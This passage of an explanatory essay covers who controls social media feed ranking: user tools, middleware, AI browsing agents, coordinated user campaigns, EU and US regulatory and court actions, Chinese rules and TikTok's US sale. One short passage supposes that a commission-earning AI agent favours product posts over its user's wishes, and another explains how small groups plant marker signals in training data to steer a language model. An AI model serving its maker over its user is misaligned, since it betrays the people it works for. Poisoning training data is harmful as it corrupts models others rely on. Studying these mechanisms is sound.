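An owner can also threaten to sue. Louis Barclay, a British developer, made an extension called Unfollow Everything, which automatically unfollowed all of a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages. Users stayed friends with the same people and could still visit their profiles, but had empty feeds. Facebook already let users unfollow people one at a time, but for somebody with hundreds of friends this was close to a nominal override, and the extension made it a real one. In 2021 Facebook sent Barclay a cease-and-desist letter and closed his accounts,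 and he withdrew the tool.

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version, Unfollow Everything 2.0, and use it to study how an empty feed affects people. In May 2024, before releasing it, he sued Meta, represented by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He asked a federal court in California to declare the tool lawful. He relied partly on Section 230, the US law best known for protecting platforms from liability for what users post. One of its clauses also protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable.

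Meta argued that a court could not judge a tool that did not yet exist. In November 2024 the judge agreed and dismissed the case without deciding whether Section 230 protects such tools. Zuckerman remained free to sue again. Developers may therefore have to build a tool and risk being sued before they can find out whether it is legal.

### Middleware and open feeds

In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed requiring large platforms to allow such tools. The group called them middleware, meaning third-party software that ranks, labels or filters a platform's content for the user. A user might choose a newspaper or a charity as her provider. The platform would give the provider access to the posts available to her, the provider would rank them, and she would see the result in the usual app.

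Fukuyama and his colleagues were mainly worried about the political power of a few companies that decide what billions of people see. They wanted to divide that power among competing providers without giving it to a government. Middleware could also have access to more of the pool than an extension does, and it would work on phones. But the platforms would have to open their systems, which the group expected to require regulation.

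Bluesky, a social network similar to X, voluntarily lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Its posts are public, and anyone can read the full stream. To create a feed about birds, someone writes a program that reads the stream and selects posts. When a user opens that feed, Bluesky requests an ordered list of post identifiers from the program, then fetches the posts and displays them. The company could refuse to show a particular feed in its own app, but another app built on the same open protocol could still offer it.

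Leonhard Balduf and colleagues measured the network in 2024 and counted tens of thousands of these feeds. Most ran on a single outside service, Skyfeed, so control over ranking can become concentrated again even when anyone is free to compete. The count also doesn't show how many people read the feeds, and many users may never switch from the defaults.

Bluesky is still small. It passed 40 million accounts in late 2025, when Facebook had more than three billion monthly users. Someone who wants Bluesky's choice of feeds but whose friends are all on Facebook would have to persuade them to move too.

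Middleware is harder to introduce where posts are private. If Ana chooses a provider to rank her Facebook feed, the provider has to read what her friend Ben wrote for a small group of people, which Ben never agreed to. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, raised this as one of the main unsolved problems with Fukuyama's proposal. The danger is real, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app that, in most cases, only their friends had used.

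Limiting providers to public posts would protect Ben but leave out the posts that Ana may care about most. Scoring posts on Ana's own device is better where practical. Piccardi and colleagues recommend it for privacy but note that large language models may have to run on an outside server. Alexandria, for example, sends posts to OpenAI.

Someone has to pay for re-ranking a feed. Participants in the experiment on X saw an average of 158 posts a day. If scoring each post with a language model cost a hundredth of a cent (an invented price), ranking one participant's feed would cost 158 × 365 × $0.0001, or about $5.80 a year. That is not much, but platforms rank posts for free because advertising covers the cost. Fukuyama's group suggested that platforms share revenue with middleware providers, which would give the providers a reason to want engagement too.

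The history of ad blockers shows how a tool's funding can conflict with its purpose. According to Gamba and colleagues, the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" advertisements through by default in 2011 and charged larger advertisers for this. A tool that people had installed to block advertising now earned money from advertisers, though users still benefited from its limits on the size and placement of these ads. uBlock Origin, a rival with no such programme, also survived.

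Ad blockers also show that user-side tools can become widely used. By one estimate, Adblock Plus had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. It offered an immediate, obvious benefit and needed no settings, whereas users of Alexandria have to decide how much they value wisdom.

In the earlier three-policy example, a perfect user-side tool would deliver policy C, which is best for the user but leaves everyone else worse off by 4. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people might promote only values that fit their politics. An extension that can move hostile posts down can also move them up for users who enjoy them, which is one reason to consider public limits on what users can choose.

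### Agents that browse for the user

An AI agent could do the same job without special access to the feed. A user might ask it for ten posts from close friends and nothing about celebrities. The agent opens the site in her browser, scrolls through her feed and shows her the posts that match, so she never sees the platform's order. Gamba and colleagues suggest that an agent might also write her a custom extension, or build her a browser with fewer restrictions, so she would no longer need to be a programmer.

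The platform can respond by detecting automated scrolling and blocking the account. It has some legitimate reason to do this, because spammers use automation too. An agent that reads private posts raises the same problem about Ben's consent as middleware does.

The company that makes the agent may have its own interests. If it earns a commission on users' purchases, for instance, the agent may favour posts that mention products. The user would then have replaced one deployed optimiser with another, and would need a way to override the new one too.

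Gamba and colleagues are more concerned about who sets the rules for what agents can do. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 and later donated to the Agentic AI Foundation. Companies that provide AI platforms sit on the foundation's governing board, but user groups have no formal role. The researchers see a parallel in email, where spam filters greatly improved inboxes while organised opposition to the filters' rules collapsed. A user may likewise be happy with her agent but unable to challenge the limits on it. The rules for agents are still new, so users could still gain a say in them.

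### Users who coordinate their clicks

Users can also change what the ranker learns from them through what they click, rate or share. This works in any app and requires no extra software. One user's clicks have little effect on anyone else's feed, but a group's can have a large one.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, a 2023 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, sets out a theory of how a group can influence a company's model by agreeing to change its members' data in the same way. The company trains the model on everyone's data, including the group's. One strategy is to plant a signal by adding a rare marker to the group's data, together with the result the group wants the model to associate with it.

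Suppose a freelancing site has a million profiles, of which 100 contain an unusual phrase and none of those 100 lists translation as a skill. If 101 other people add both the phrase and "translation" to their profiles, most profiles with the phrase now list translation. A model that relied only on the phrase would predict translation for anyone who used it. The group needs only about 0.01 per cent of users because so few other people use the phrase. Hardt and colleagues tested strategies like this on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés and found that very small groups could strongly influence a language model's predictions.

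Recommenders can be harder for users to influence, because they often simplify their data by discarding weak patterns. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a recommender that learns only the main patterns in users' ratings. Mainstream users get what they like, but fans of a niche item get popular items they don't want, because the recommender has discarded the pattern of their tastes. A group of mainstream users can help these fans by giving the niche item ratings they would not otherwise give it.

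A made-up example shows how many helpers this could take. A site has 100 popular books, each rated 5 by a different set of 100 readers, and one niche book, rated 5 by four fans. In this simple case, the strength of each book's rating pattern is the sum of its squared ratings, or 100 × 25 = 2,500 for a popular book and 4 × 25 = 100 for the niche one. The recommender ignores patterns with a strength of 1,000 or less, so it never learns what the four fans want.

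Now C of the mainstream readers, spread evenly across the popular books, each give the niche book a 2. This adds 4C to its strength. But the helpers also like popular books, which makes the patterns harder to tell apart, and the model subtracts C to allow for this. It guarantees that the four fans will get their book, and everyone else will still get theirs, if

min(2,500, 100 + 4C) − C > 1,000

| Helpers (C) | Left-hand side | Success guaranteed? |
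|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 400 | No |
| 300 | 1,000 | No |
| 301 | 1,003 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | Yes |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | No |

The group therefore needs at least 301 people, about 3 per cent of all readers, to be sure of helping four. Fewer might be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Too many helpers can also be a problem, since the recommender may start to confuse mainstream readers with niche ones. To choose a suitable rating, the group would need to know or estimate several facts about the recommender and other users' tastes, which platforms rarely publish.

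Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it as if 80 per cent of the readers of the most popular books had each added a book by one of ten little-known authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended Allan Stratton's book to about 10 per cent of the test readers who had chosen it. Afterwards it recommended the book to all of them, and its overall accuracy barely changed. But there were only 21 such readers, and a real campaign could expect far less than 80 per cent participation. The researchers think smaller groups would also work but did not test this.

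In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. TikTok users have organised campaigns to boost authors from marginalised groups whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

An owner has less reason to resist these campaigns than to resist Unfollow Everything, because the campaigns increase engagement. In the book example, 301 helpers add 602 rating points to a total of 50,020, a rise of 1.2 per cent. Fedorova and colleagues conclude that a protest against the algorithm can benefit the platform. But their result covers only campaigns to promote something, and a campaign to make feeds less absorbing would reduce the owner's score.

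Bots and organised groups of hostile reviewers can use the same method to promote or bury whatever they like. A platform that discounts coordinated activity to stop them may also discount a sincere campaign, since both can look like a sudden burst of similar clicks.

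## How regulators and courts change a feed

A user who re-ranks her own feed doesn't change anyone else's. In the three-policy example, people outside the feed lose 3 under maximum engagement (A), and one user's settings make almost no difference to that loss. If every user got exactly what she asked for (C), the loss would rise to 4. Someone facing a crowd of strangers provoked by a ranker has no setting that would help, and may not even have an account.

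Children have controls over their feeds, but a twelve-year-old's consent doesn't usually settle whether a product is safe for her. Her parents could decide instead, though the earlier figures for Instagram suggest that few parents use its supervision tools.

A regulator, court or legislature can impose legal duties on a company on behalf of people who have no access to its settings. In the EU, a large platform must assess and reduce the risks it creates, and a regulator judges whether it has done enough. In the United States, states have sued platforms under general consumer and nuisance law, and some have passed laws about feeds for minors.

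### The European procedure

The Digital Services Act, which also gives users the feed switch described earlier, puts extra duties on the largest platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties in these steps:

1. Under Article 34, the platform assesses at least once a year the "systemic risks" that its service creates, including risks to mental and physical wellbeing. It has to consider how its recommender affects them.
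2. Under Article 35, it takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. The article's list of possible measures includes changing the recommender.
3. Once a year an independent auditor, whom the platform pays, checks its compliance. If the platform rejects the auditor's recommendations, it must explain why.
4. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings, demand internal documents and send the platform preliminary findings.
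5. The platform can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission also consults a board of national regulators.
6. The platform can offer commitments under Article 71, and the Commission can make them binding. If it doesn't accept commitments, it can drop the case or issue a non-compliance decision.
7. A decision can carry a fine of up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

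In preliminary findings, the Commission sets out what it thinks a company did wrong, before the company has given its full answer. These findings are not decisions and don't oblige the company to change anything.

Commitments can produce a result quickly. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case. But the programme was new and ran in only two EU countries, so TikTok gave up little. In 2026 the Commission issued several sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, three of which concern the design of the main feeds on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

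### Scrolling without end

The case the European Commission announced on 6 February 2026 concerned four parts of TikTok: infinite scroll, which loads new videos for as long as the user keeps scrolling; autoplay, which starts them without a tap; push notifications; and the personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) faults the company's risk assessment for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

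The Commission thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls demanded too much time and skill from parents. TikTok's own finding that its 60-minute limit barely reduced teenagers' use supports the criticism of the screen-time tools. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would contest them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

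On 10 July the European Commission made much the same case against Meta. It said the time tools on Facebook and Instagram, including those on by default for teenagers, were also easy to dismiss and did not meaningfully reduce use. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) proposes turning autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, adding effective breaks and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta has the right to reply before any decision, and has denied wrongdoing in similar cases in the United States.

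Anyone can check whether autoplay is off, but it is much harder to test whether a feed is "less engagement-oriented". Meta could cut the weight on predicted comments by a tenth, leave the rest of the formula alone and say that it had complied, even though the feed might look the same to every user.

### The rabbit-hole case

In November the Commission turned to TikTok's ranking algorithm. The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* reports that a senior EU official said the February findings had been about features, and admitted that the new ones targeted TikTok's engagement-based business model.

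The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it she gets. The Commission says this repetition can damage her mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. This can happen even if no video breaks TikTok's rules, so removing the worst ones doesn't solve the problem.

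The most specific criticism concerns the "not interested" button. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less of something. Suppose a ranker scores each video by the share of it that a user will probably watch, and subtracts 0.2 if she has pressed "not interested" on similar ones. She has pressed it on weight-loss videos but will probably watch 90 per cent of the next one, so it scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A music video that she will probably watch 60 per cent of scores 0.6 and comes second, even though she never complained about music. If the ranker ignored viewing time, the scores would be −0.2 and 0, and the music video would come first. Viewing time is also ambiguous, because it is the same whether she enjoyed a video or couldn't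 look away.

The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. This comes closer to an order about the proxy objective than anything in the earlier cases.

Some outside research supports the criticism of the button. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes tests in which computer scientists at Northwestern University found that users' signals changed the feed, but only temporarily. Amnesty International, which campaigns against TikTok's design, reports that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in under an hour. Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) discusses that work. Researchers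 can use a test account to establish what the ranker will show, but not how many real children see such a stream or how it affects them.

TikTok itself accepted in its 2025 risk assessment that repeated viewing of permitted videos can harm wellbeing (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The company uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos, but it doesn't disclose in the assessment how many similar videos in a row it allows. It rates the risk of a broad category, which also covers things like dangerous challenges, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

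Isola's best point is that TikTok based the lower rating partly on its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also measured its user tools by how many people used them, not by what happened to their feeds afterwards.

TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). The company had not yet formally replied when Dittmer wrote on 16 November.

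### Whether the Act requires any of this

A regulator should punish a company only under a rule clear enough that the company could have known what it required. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act fail this test when the Commission uses them to demand that autoplay be off. Neither article mentions autoplay, infinite scroll or optimising for engagement. The Commission can publish guidelines on particular risks under Article 35 after a public consultation, but Morgan points out that it has published none on addictive design.

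This objection is stronger against some of the Commission's claims than others. TikTok can fairly argue that the Act didn't require it to stop using viewing time. It would be harder to argue that it had no way of knowing it should look into repeated exposure, since its own report identifies the risk. A court may therefore uphold the charge that TikTok assessed the risk badly, even if it rejects the demand for a particular redesign.

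Morgan suspects that the Commission mainly wants a bargaining position. In its case against X, the Commission took about 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a decision. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its verification badges, advertising archive and refusal to give researchers data, not over how it ranks posts. At the same pace, decisions would arrive in July 2027 on TikTok's design, December 2027 on Meta's and April 2028 on rabbit holes, and appeals would take years more. A company that dislikes the uncertainty might prefer to offer commitments now.

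A negotiated change could help users sooner than a court victory, but the public would see little of the bargaining. Outsiders also can't easily judge a case without reading the evidence. As of 2 March, the Commission had still not published the February findings themselves, which it first had to redact (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

Dittmer, who wants much stronger action than Morgan does, also asks for clearer rules. She says the Act relies on the platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove that a company has fallen short of standards nobody has spelled out. She wants the EU to set binding design standards and make companies prove they meet them. The EU is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which Isola says may require effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay.

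### A judge in New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then considered whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, the legal term for something that interferes with rights shared by the whole public.

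On 6 August he ruled that they were. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), he found that the harm to children had spread beyond the apps into schools, hospitals and police work. A user's switch can't recover the costs of that wider harm, which correspond to the "others" column in the three-policy example.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for five years of services, $420 million of it for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid shortened it and reduced the amounts because TikTok, Snapchat and other apps had contributed to the same harms.

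He also ordered changes to the apps for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- They can spend at most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.
- Meta must not send them push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on school days. Urgent alerts and messages from people they are connected to can still get through.
- Meta must hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show it.

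On a school day, the notification rule leaves eight hours in which Meta can send teenagers notifications. The cap on use is looser, at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and would mostly affect the heaviest users. Teenagers on TikTok averaged 108.5 minutes a day before its time limit, which is about 54 hours a month. In Meta's data, the top 1 per cent of New Mexico teenagers spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook alone, which is at least 145 hours a month.

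The judge accepted evidence that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health problem that they would not have without social media. The estimate comes from a survey, which makes it hard to separate cause from coincidence. Meta's expert disputed it, but the judge found the expert's analysis incomplete. The estimate also covers social media as a whole, not ranking alone. Sonia Livingstone, a researcher on children and digital media, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Education Week, that the evidence on any one feature is weaker because the features cause harm in combination. An order that removes some of them could therefore prevent less harm than the one-in-ten estimate suggests.

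### What the judge would not order

New Mexico also asked for changes to the recommendation algorithm, infinite scroll and autoplay. Biedscheid agreed with the state that these features encourage problematic use, but refused to order any of the changes.

Meta's lawyers had argued that the company is like a factory, which a court can order to cut its emissions but can't tell what to make. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating posts and advertisements as the product and harm to children as the pollution. The comparison works for notifications, which Meta can pause without changing any posts, but it works badly for ranking, because the order of posts is part of what Meta produces and, according to the state, also part of what causes the harm.

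Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the claim was about Meta's design, not users' posts. But the judge wrote that an order about ranking would "directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*). He concluded that such an order would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta can therefore owe money for the effects of a design that the court will not order it to change.

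He also objected on practical grounds that the state's proposals for the algorithm were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", a description that would also fit "less engagement-oriented". He also rejected an independent child safety monitor, who would have had the power to decide what to measure and how much harm was acceptable.

Finally, he said that other apps use the same features and that restricting Meta alone could harm its business. Suppose two apps each earn 5 with autoplay on, and would each earn 4 if both turned it off. If only one turns it off, it earns 2, because teenagers move to its rival. Neither has a financial reason to turn it off first, but a rule for both would reduce each one's earnings by only 1. Biedscheid held that legislatures and government agencies should make such rules. A law covering all apps would solve the competition problem, but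 his constitutional objection would remain, since the First Amendment binds legislatures as well as courts.

Meta said it would appeal. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" (KANW, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). He planned to put a bill to the state legislature in the meantime. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period for the changes pauses during an appeal.

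### When a ranking counts as speech

The leading Supreme Court case on the constitutional question is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

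Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless gave the lower courts some guidance in her majority opinion. A platform that compiles a feed by its own content standards is making expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, and a state can't override those choices just to get a better balance of opinions. She added that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that courts might treat an algorithm differently if it simply shows people what they will probably like.

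On that reasoning, a ranker that only maximised engagement would have the weakest claim to be speech. Real feeds combine engagement with other aims. TikTok's dispersion models reflect the company's view of what people shouldn't see too much of, and X's formula penalises posts that people are likely to report. A company could cite such safety measures as evidence that its feed is an editorial product, so adding them might make the rest of the ranking harder to regulate.

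California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars companies from showing an "addictive feed" to anyone they know to be a minor unless a parent consents. An addictive feed is roughly one that selects posts using data about the user. From 2027 companies also have to work out which users are minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes a similar approach. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules for it in September 2025, and its limits on feeds take effect 180 days after she finalises them. Both laws let parents decide whether a minor can have such a feed, but neither sets a new objective for the ranker.

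NetChoice challenged the California law too. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications but not those on feeds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court also declined to block the feed rules. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, and that NetChoice, as a trade association, could not prove its members' feeds were expressive all at once. It did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts by default.

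Those outcomes are almost the reverse of New Mexico's, where Judge Biedscheid ordered notification pauses and hidden like counts but thought he could not order changes to the feed. He was correcting the conduct of one company he had found responsible for a nuisance, while California was making a rule for a whole industry. Even with that difference, lawmakers can't safely conclude from these cases which controls the Constitution allows.

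PPC Land reports that on 5 August 2026, the day before the New Mexico ruling, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech, in a case about what it describes as California's age-appropriate design law. If higher courts adopt that view, much of Biedscheid's constitutional reason for leaving the ranking alone will no longer apply, at least for children.

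### A settlement with most of the country

On 26 August 2026 Meta announced a settlement that ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, soon after it began. The trial combined lawsuits that 29 states filed in 2023, and the states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that the company still denied wrongdoing and that the deal needed Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's approval.

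The group of attorneys general that settled with Meta was larger than the original one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* reports 51 attorneys general and a settlement of up to $17.1 billion. The terms include time limits, night-time restrictions, age checks and changes to some engagement features, according to a policy director quoted by Tech Policy Press (2026). The institute welcomes the product changes but says the deal leaves important engagement-maximising features on by default.

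A settlement can include changes that a court might not have been able to order, because the company agrees to them. It can also cover competitors that agree to join. A second phase of Meta's settlement would extend the limits on children's use to these companies, so Meta has a reason to want its rivals included.

An independent auditor would check Meta's compliance and could report directly to a committee of the states. Meta would have to write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor found, but Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* reports that the auditor's recommendations would otherwise not be binding. That is more outside scrutiny than in New Mexico, where Meta has to report on its own progress to the court and the state twice a year.

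A public override meant to protect children can also harm adults. To find out who is under 18, Meta has to collect information about everyone, which critics in Lawfare say would threaten people's ability to use the internet anonymously.

### Which orders reach the proxy

The table lists controls that the Commission, the courts and the state legislatures have used or proposed. It shows how each would affect the ranker's objective and what an outsider would need to check it. The last row is a possibility that follows from Isola's argument about measuring outcomes, and no authority in these cases has ordered it.

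| Control | Effect on the objective | What an outsider would check |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or payment for past harm | None, unless the owner expects another | Whether the company paid |
| Monthly time limit | None; the feed stops after heavy use | Hours per account, and whether the company has the user's age right |
| Default setting, such as autoplay off | None on the score, but less automatic viewing | A new account, and whether the setting lasts |
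| No personalised feed for minors without consent | Removes the ranker for those who don't get consent | Test accounts, plus the company's data on ages and consent |
| Ban on using viewing time | Changes the score itself | The code and weights in live use |
| Limit on repeated videos about one theme | Restricts what the score can produce | Test accounts and records of real users' feeds |

A fine for past conduct does little by itself to change a feed. In the three-policy example, the owner gets 5 from A and 3 from B, the balanced feed. If it must pay 4 for past conduct whichever it chooses, it gets 1 from A and −1 from B, so it still prefers A. Only the prospect of another fine for staying with A can change its choice, and that fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed 2, the difference between the two payoffs. If the chance is one in four, the fine must be more than 8,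 and larger still if it would come years later.

The fines actually imposed are small compared with the revenue at stake. Meta took $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so the $942 million it owes in New Mexico is about a day and a half of advertising revenue. But New Mexico is a small state, with about 195,000 teenage Instagram users in March 2024, and fifty such judgments would be a significant sum. At Meta's second-quarter rate of income, the EU's 6 per cent cap would allow a fine of about $14 billion, which is enough to change a company's plans if it thinks the Commission will impose it.

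A time limit is easier to enforce but doesn't change the ranker's objective. For the first 90 hours of the month, Meta's system can optimise for a teenager's attention as before.

Banning the use of viewing time to rank videos targets the proxy directly, but it might have side effects. YouTube adopted watch time because ranking by clicks rewarded clickbait. TikTok would probably rely more on likes, shares and comments, and predicted replies caused problems of their own on X. An engineer could rebuild much of the missing signal from related data, such as whether someone replayed a video or how soon she opened the next one, so the ban would need to cover these substitutes too. To check compliance, the Commission would have to inspect the running system, and the Act lets it demand access to a platform's algorithms and an explanation of them. Published code would not be enough, because a platform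 can leave out the weights it actually uses, as X did.

Testing the results avoids some of this. Suppose a regulator sets up 100 accounts that linger on weight-loss videos, press "not interested" and then scroll through 200 more videos each. If the average number of weight-loss videos among those 200 falls from 60 before a change to 12 after it, the change has worked in that test, whatever the engineers did to the formula. The company might learn to recognise the test accounts, much as Meta's staff in Japan cleaned up the searches that outsiders were likely to run, so the regulator would also need records from real users.

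A limit of this kind would satisfy Biedscheid's demand for something objective and measurable, and it would target the harm more precisely than a ban on viewing time. In the United States, though, it might face a harder constitutional test than such a ban because it singles out videos by subject, and American courts are most suspicious of rules that depend on what speech is about.

It is too early to measure what these cases have done for children. The Commission's findings aren't yet binding, and the New Mexico ruling set no deadline for Meta's changes. The effect of TikTok's passcode screen is a poor guide to the effect of a 90-hour cap, since teenagers could enter the code and keep using the app. If the New Mexico order takes effect, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring Arizona before and after the change, provided Meta releases figures on their hours of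 use. The comparison would lose most of its value if the national settlement brought similar limits to Arizona at the same time.

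## When the state is the wrong party to hold the override

The public overrides described so far targeted harms such as children's compulsive use of an app. But governments also have their own interests in what people read. A ruling party can benefit from a feed that hides its critics, much as an owner can profit from one that provokes arguments. If that party controls the override, it may ignore the harm to users and use the override for its own benefit.

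### China's off switch and its duty to promote

Four Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), shows that the rules give users some rights similar to those in Europe. Under Article 17, a company must let users opt out of recommendations based on their personal characteristics, or give them "a convenient option to switch off" algorithmic recommendations. Users can also delete the tags a company uses to describe them. Article 8 bans models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending.

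The rules also direct what feeds should promote. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for upbeat material that fits the Communist Party's line. Article 11 requires them to set up ways for staff to intervene by hand, and to display approved material on front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate topic lists or search rankings to influence public opinion, so they can't promote a topic for their own political purposes even though they must do so for the state's.

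Users can't avoid these rules by turning off personalisation. A news app would then stop using their reading history, but it would still show them the front page and the trending list, where Article 11 applies.

Some evidence suggests that companies complied with the user's half of the rules. CSIS's *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary in English translation, reports that the switch had appeared in many common apps, and its author tried it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Taobao, a shopping app. The commentary doesn't show how many people use the switch or how often regulators punish companies for hiding it. The penalties are small. A company that breaks Article 17 gets a warning and a deadline, and faces a suspension of updates and a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) only if it refuses to comply or the case is serious.

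The rules set no fine for breaches of Articles 6 and 11 and refer to other laws instead, but regulators have acted forcefully on the same subject. In September 2025 the CAC disciplined three large social platforms, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou, over their trending lists. It complained that Xiaohongshu's list carried too many items about celebrities' private lives. In 2018, before the rules existed, regulators permanently closed a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance's founder publicly apologised for straying from "socialist core values" and promised to increase the company's content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

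These cases show that the Chinese state steers what platforms promote. They don't show how companies changed their ranking weights, and they involved gossip and crude jokes, not political criticism.

### A ban that the president could postpone

American politicians worried that China could use ByteDance to steer what Americans saw on TikTok and collect data about them. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The journalist Charlie Savage reports that violators faced fines of up to $5,000 per user. With 170 million American users, a single company's fine could in theory reach $850 billion.

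According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, a federal appeals court upheld the law on two grounds, data collection and covert manipulation of content. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, but Howe's *Supreme Court upholds TikTok ban* explains that the justices relied on the concerns about data. The Daily Signal notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch praised his colleagues for not endorsing the government's argument about manipulation, which he thought came too close to permitting censorship. The judgment therefore allows Congress to force a sale to protect data, but doesn't settle whether Congress could do so solely because it feared what a foreign owner might show people.

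TikTok went offline in the United States the next day and came back on 19 January with a message crediting "President Trump's efforts", although Donald Trump did not take office until the 20th. He then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and extended the reprieve several times, by a few months each time. His attorney general, Pam Bondi, wrote to Apple, Google, Oracle and other companies, assuring them they could keep working with TikTok. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) calls the legal theory in those letters a radical claim of presidential power.

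For a year, TikTok's business in the United States depended on the president not enforcing a law that the Supreme Court had upheld. The message to users is documented, but no public evidence shows that Trump asked for it, or for anything else on the app, in return for the reprieves.

### Who controls TikTok's recommender now

Under the law, a sale counts only if the president determines that no foreign adversary will control the app afterwards and that its American business will not keep an operational relationship with ByteDance. The second condition rules out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm", statutory wording that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026).

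Trump approved a plan in September 2025, and the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, Oracle (a cloud computing company), Silver Lake (an American investment firm) and MGX (backed by Abu Dhabi's government) each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1 per cent. The venture retrains and tests the recommender on American users' data, and decides which posts break the rules. Oracle stores the recommender and helps to check its code. TikTok's global business still runs advertising and shopping in the United States, and Fortune expects the arrangement to keep earning ByteDance significant revenue.

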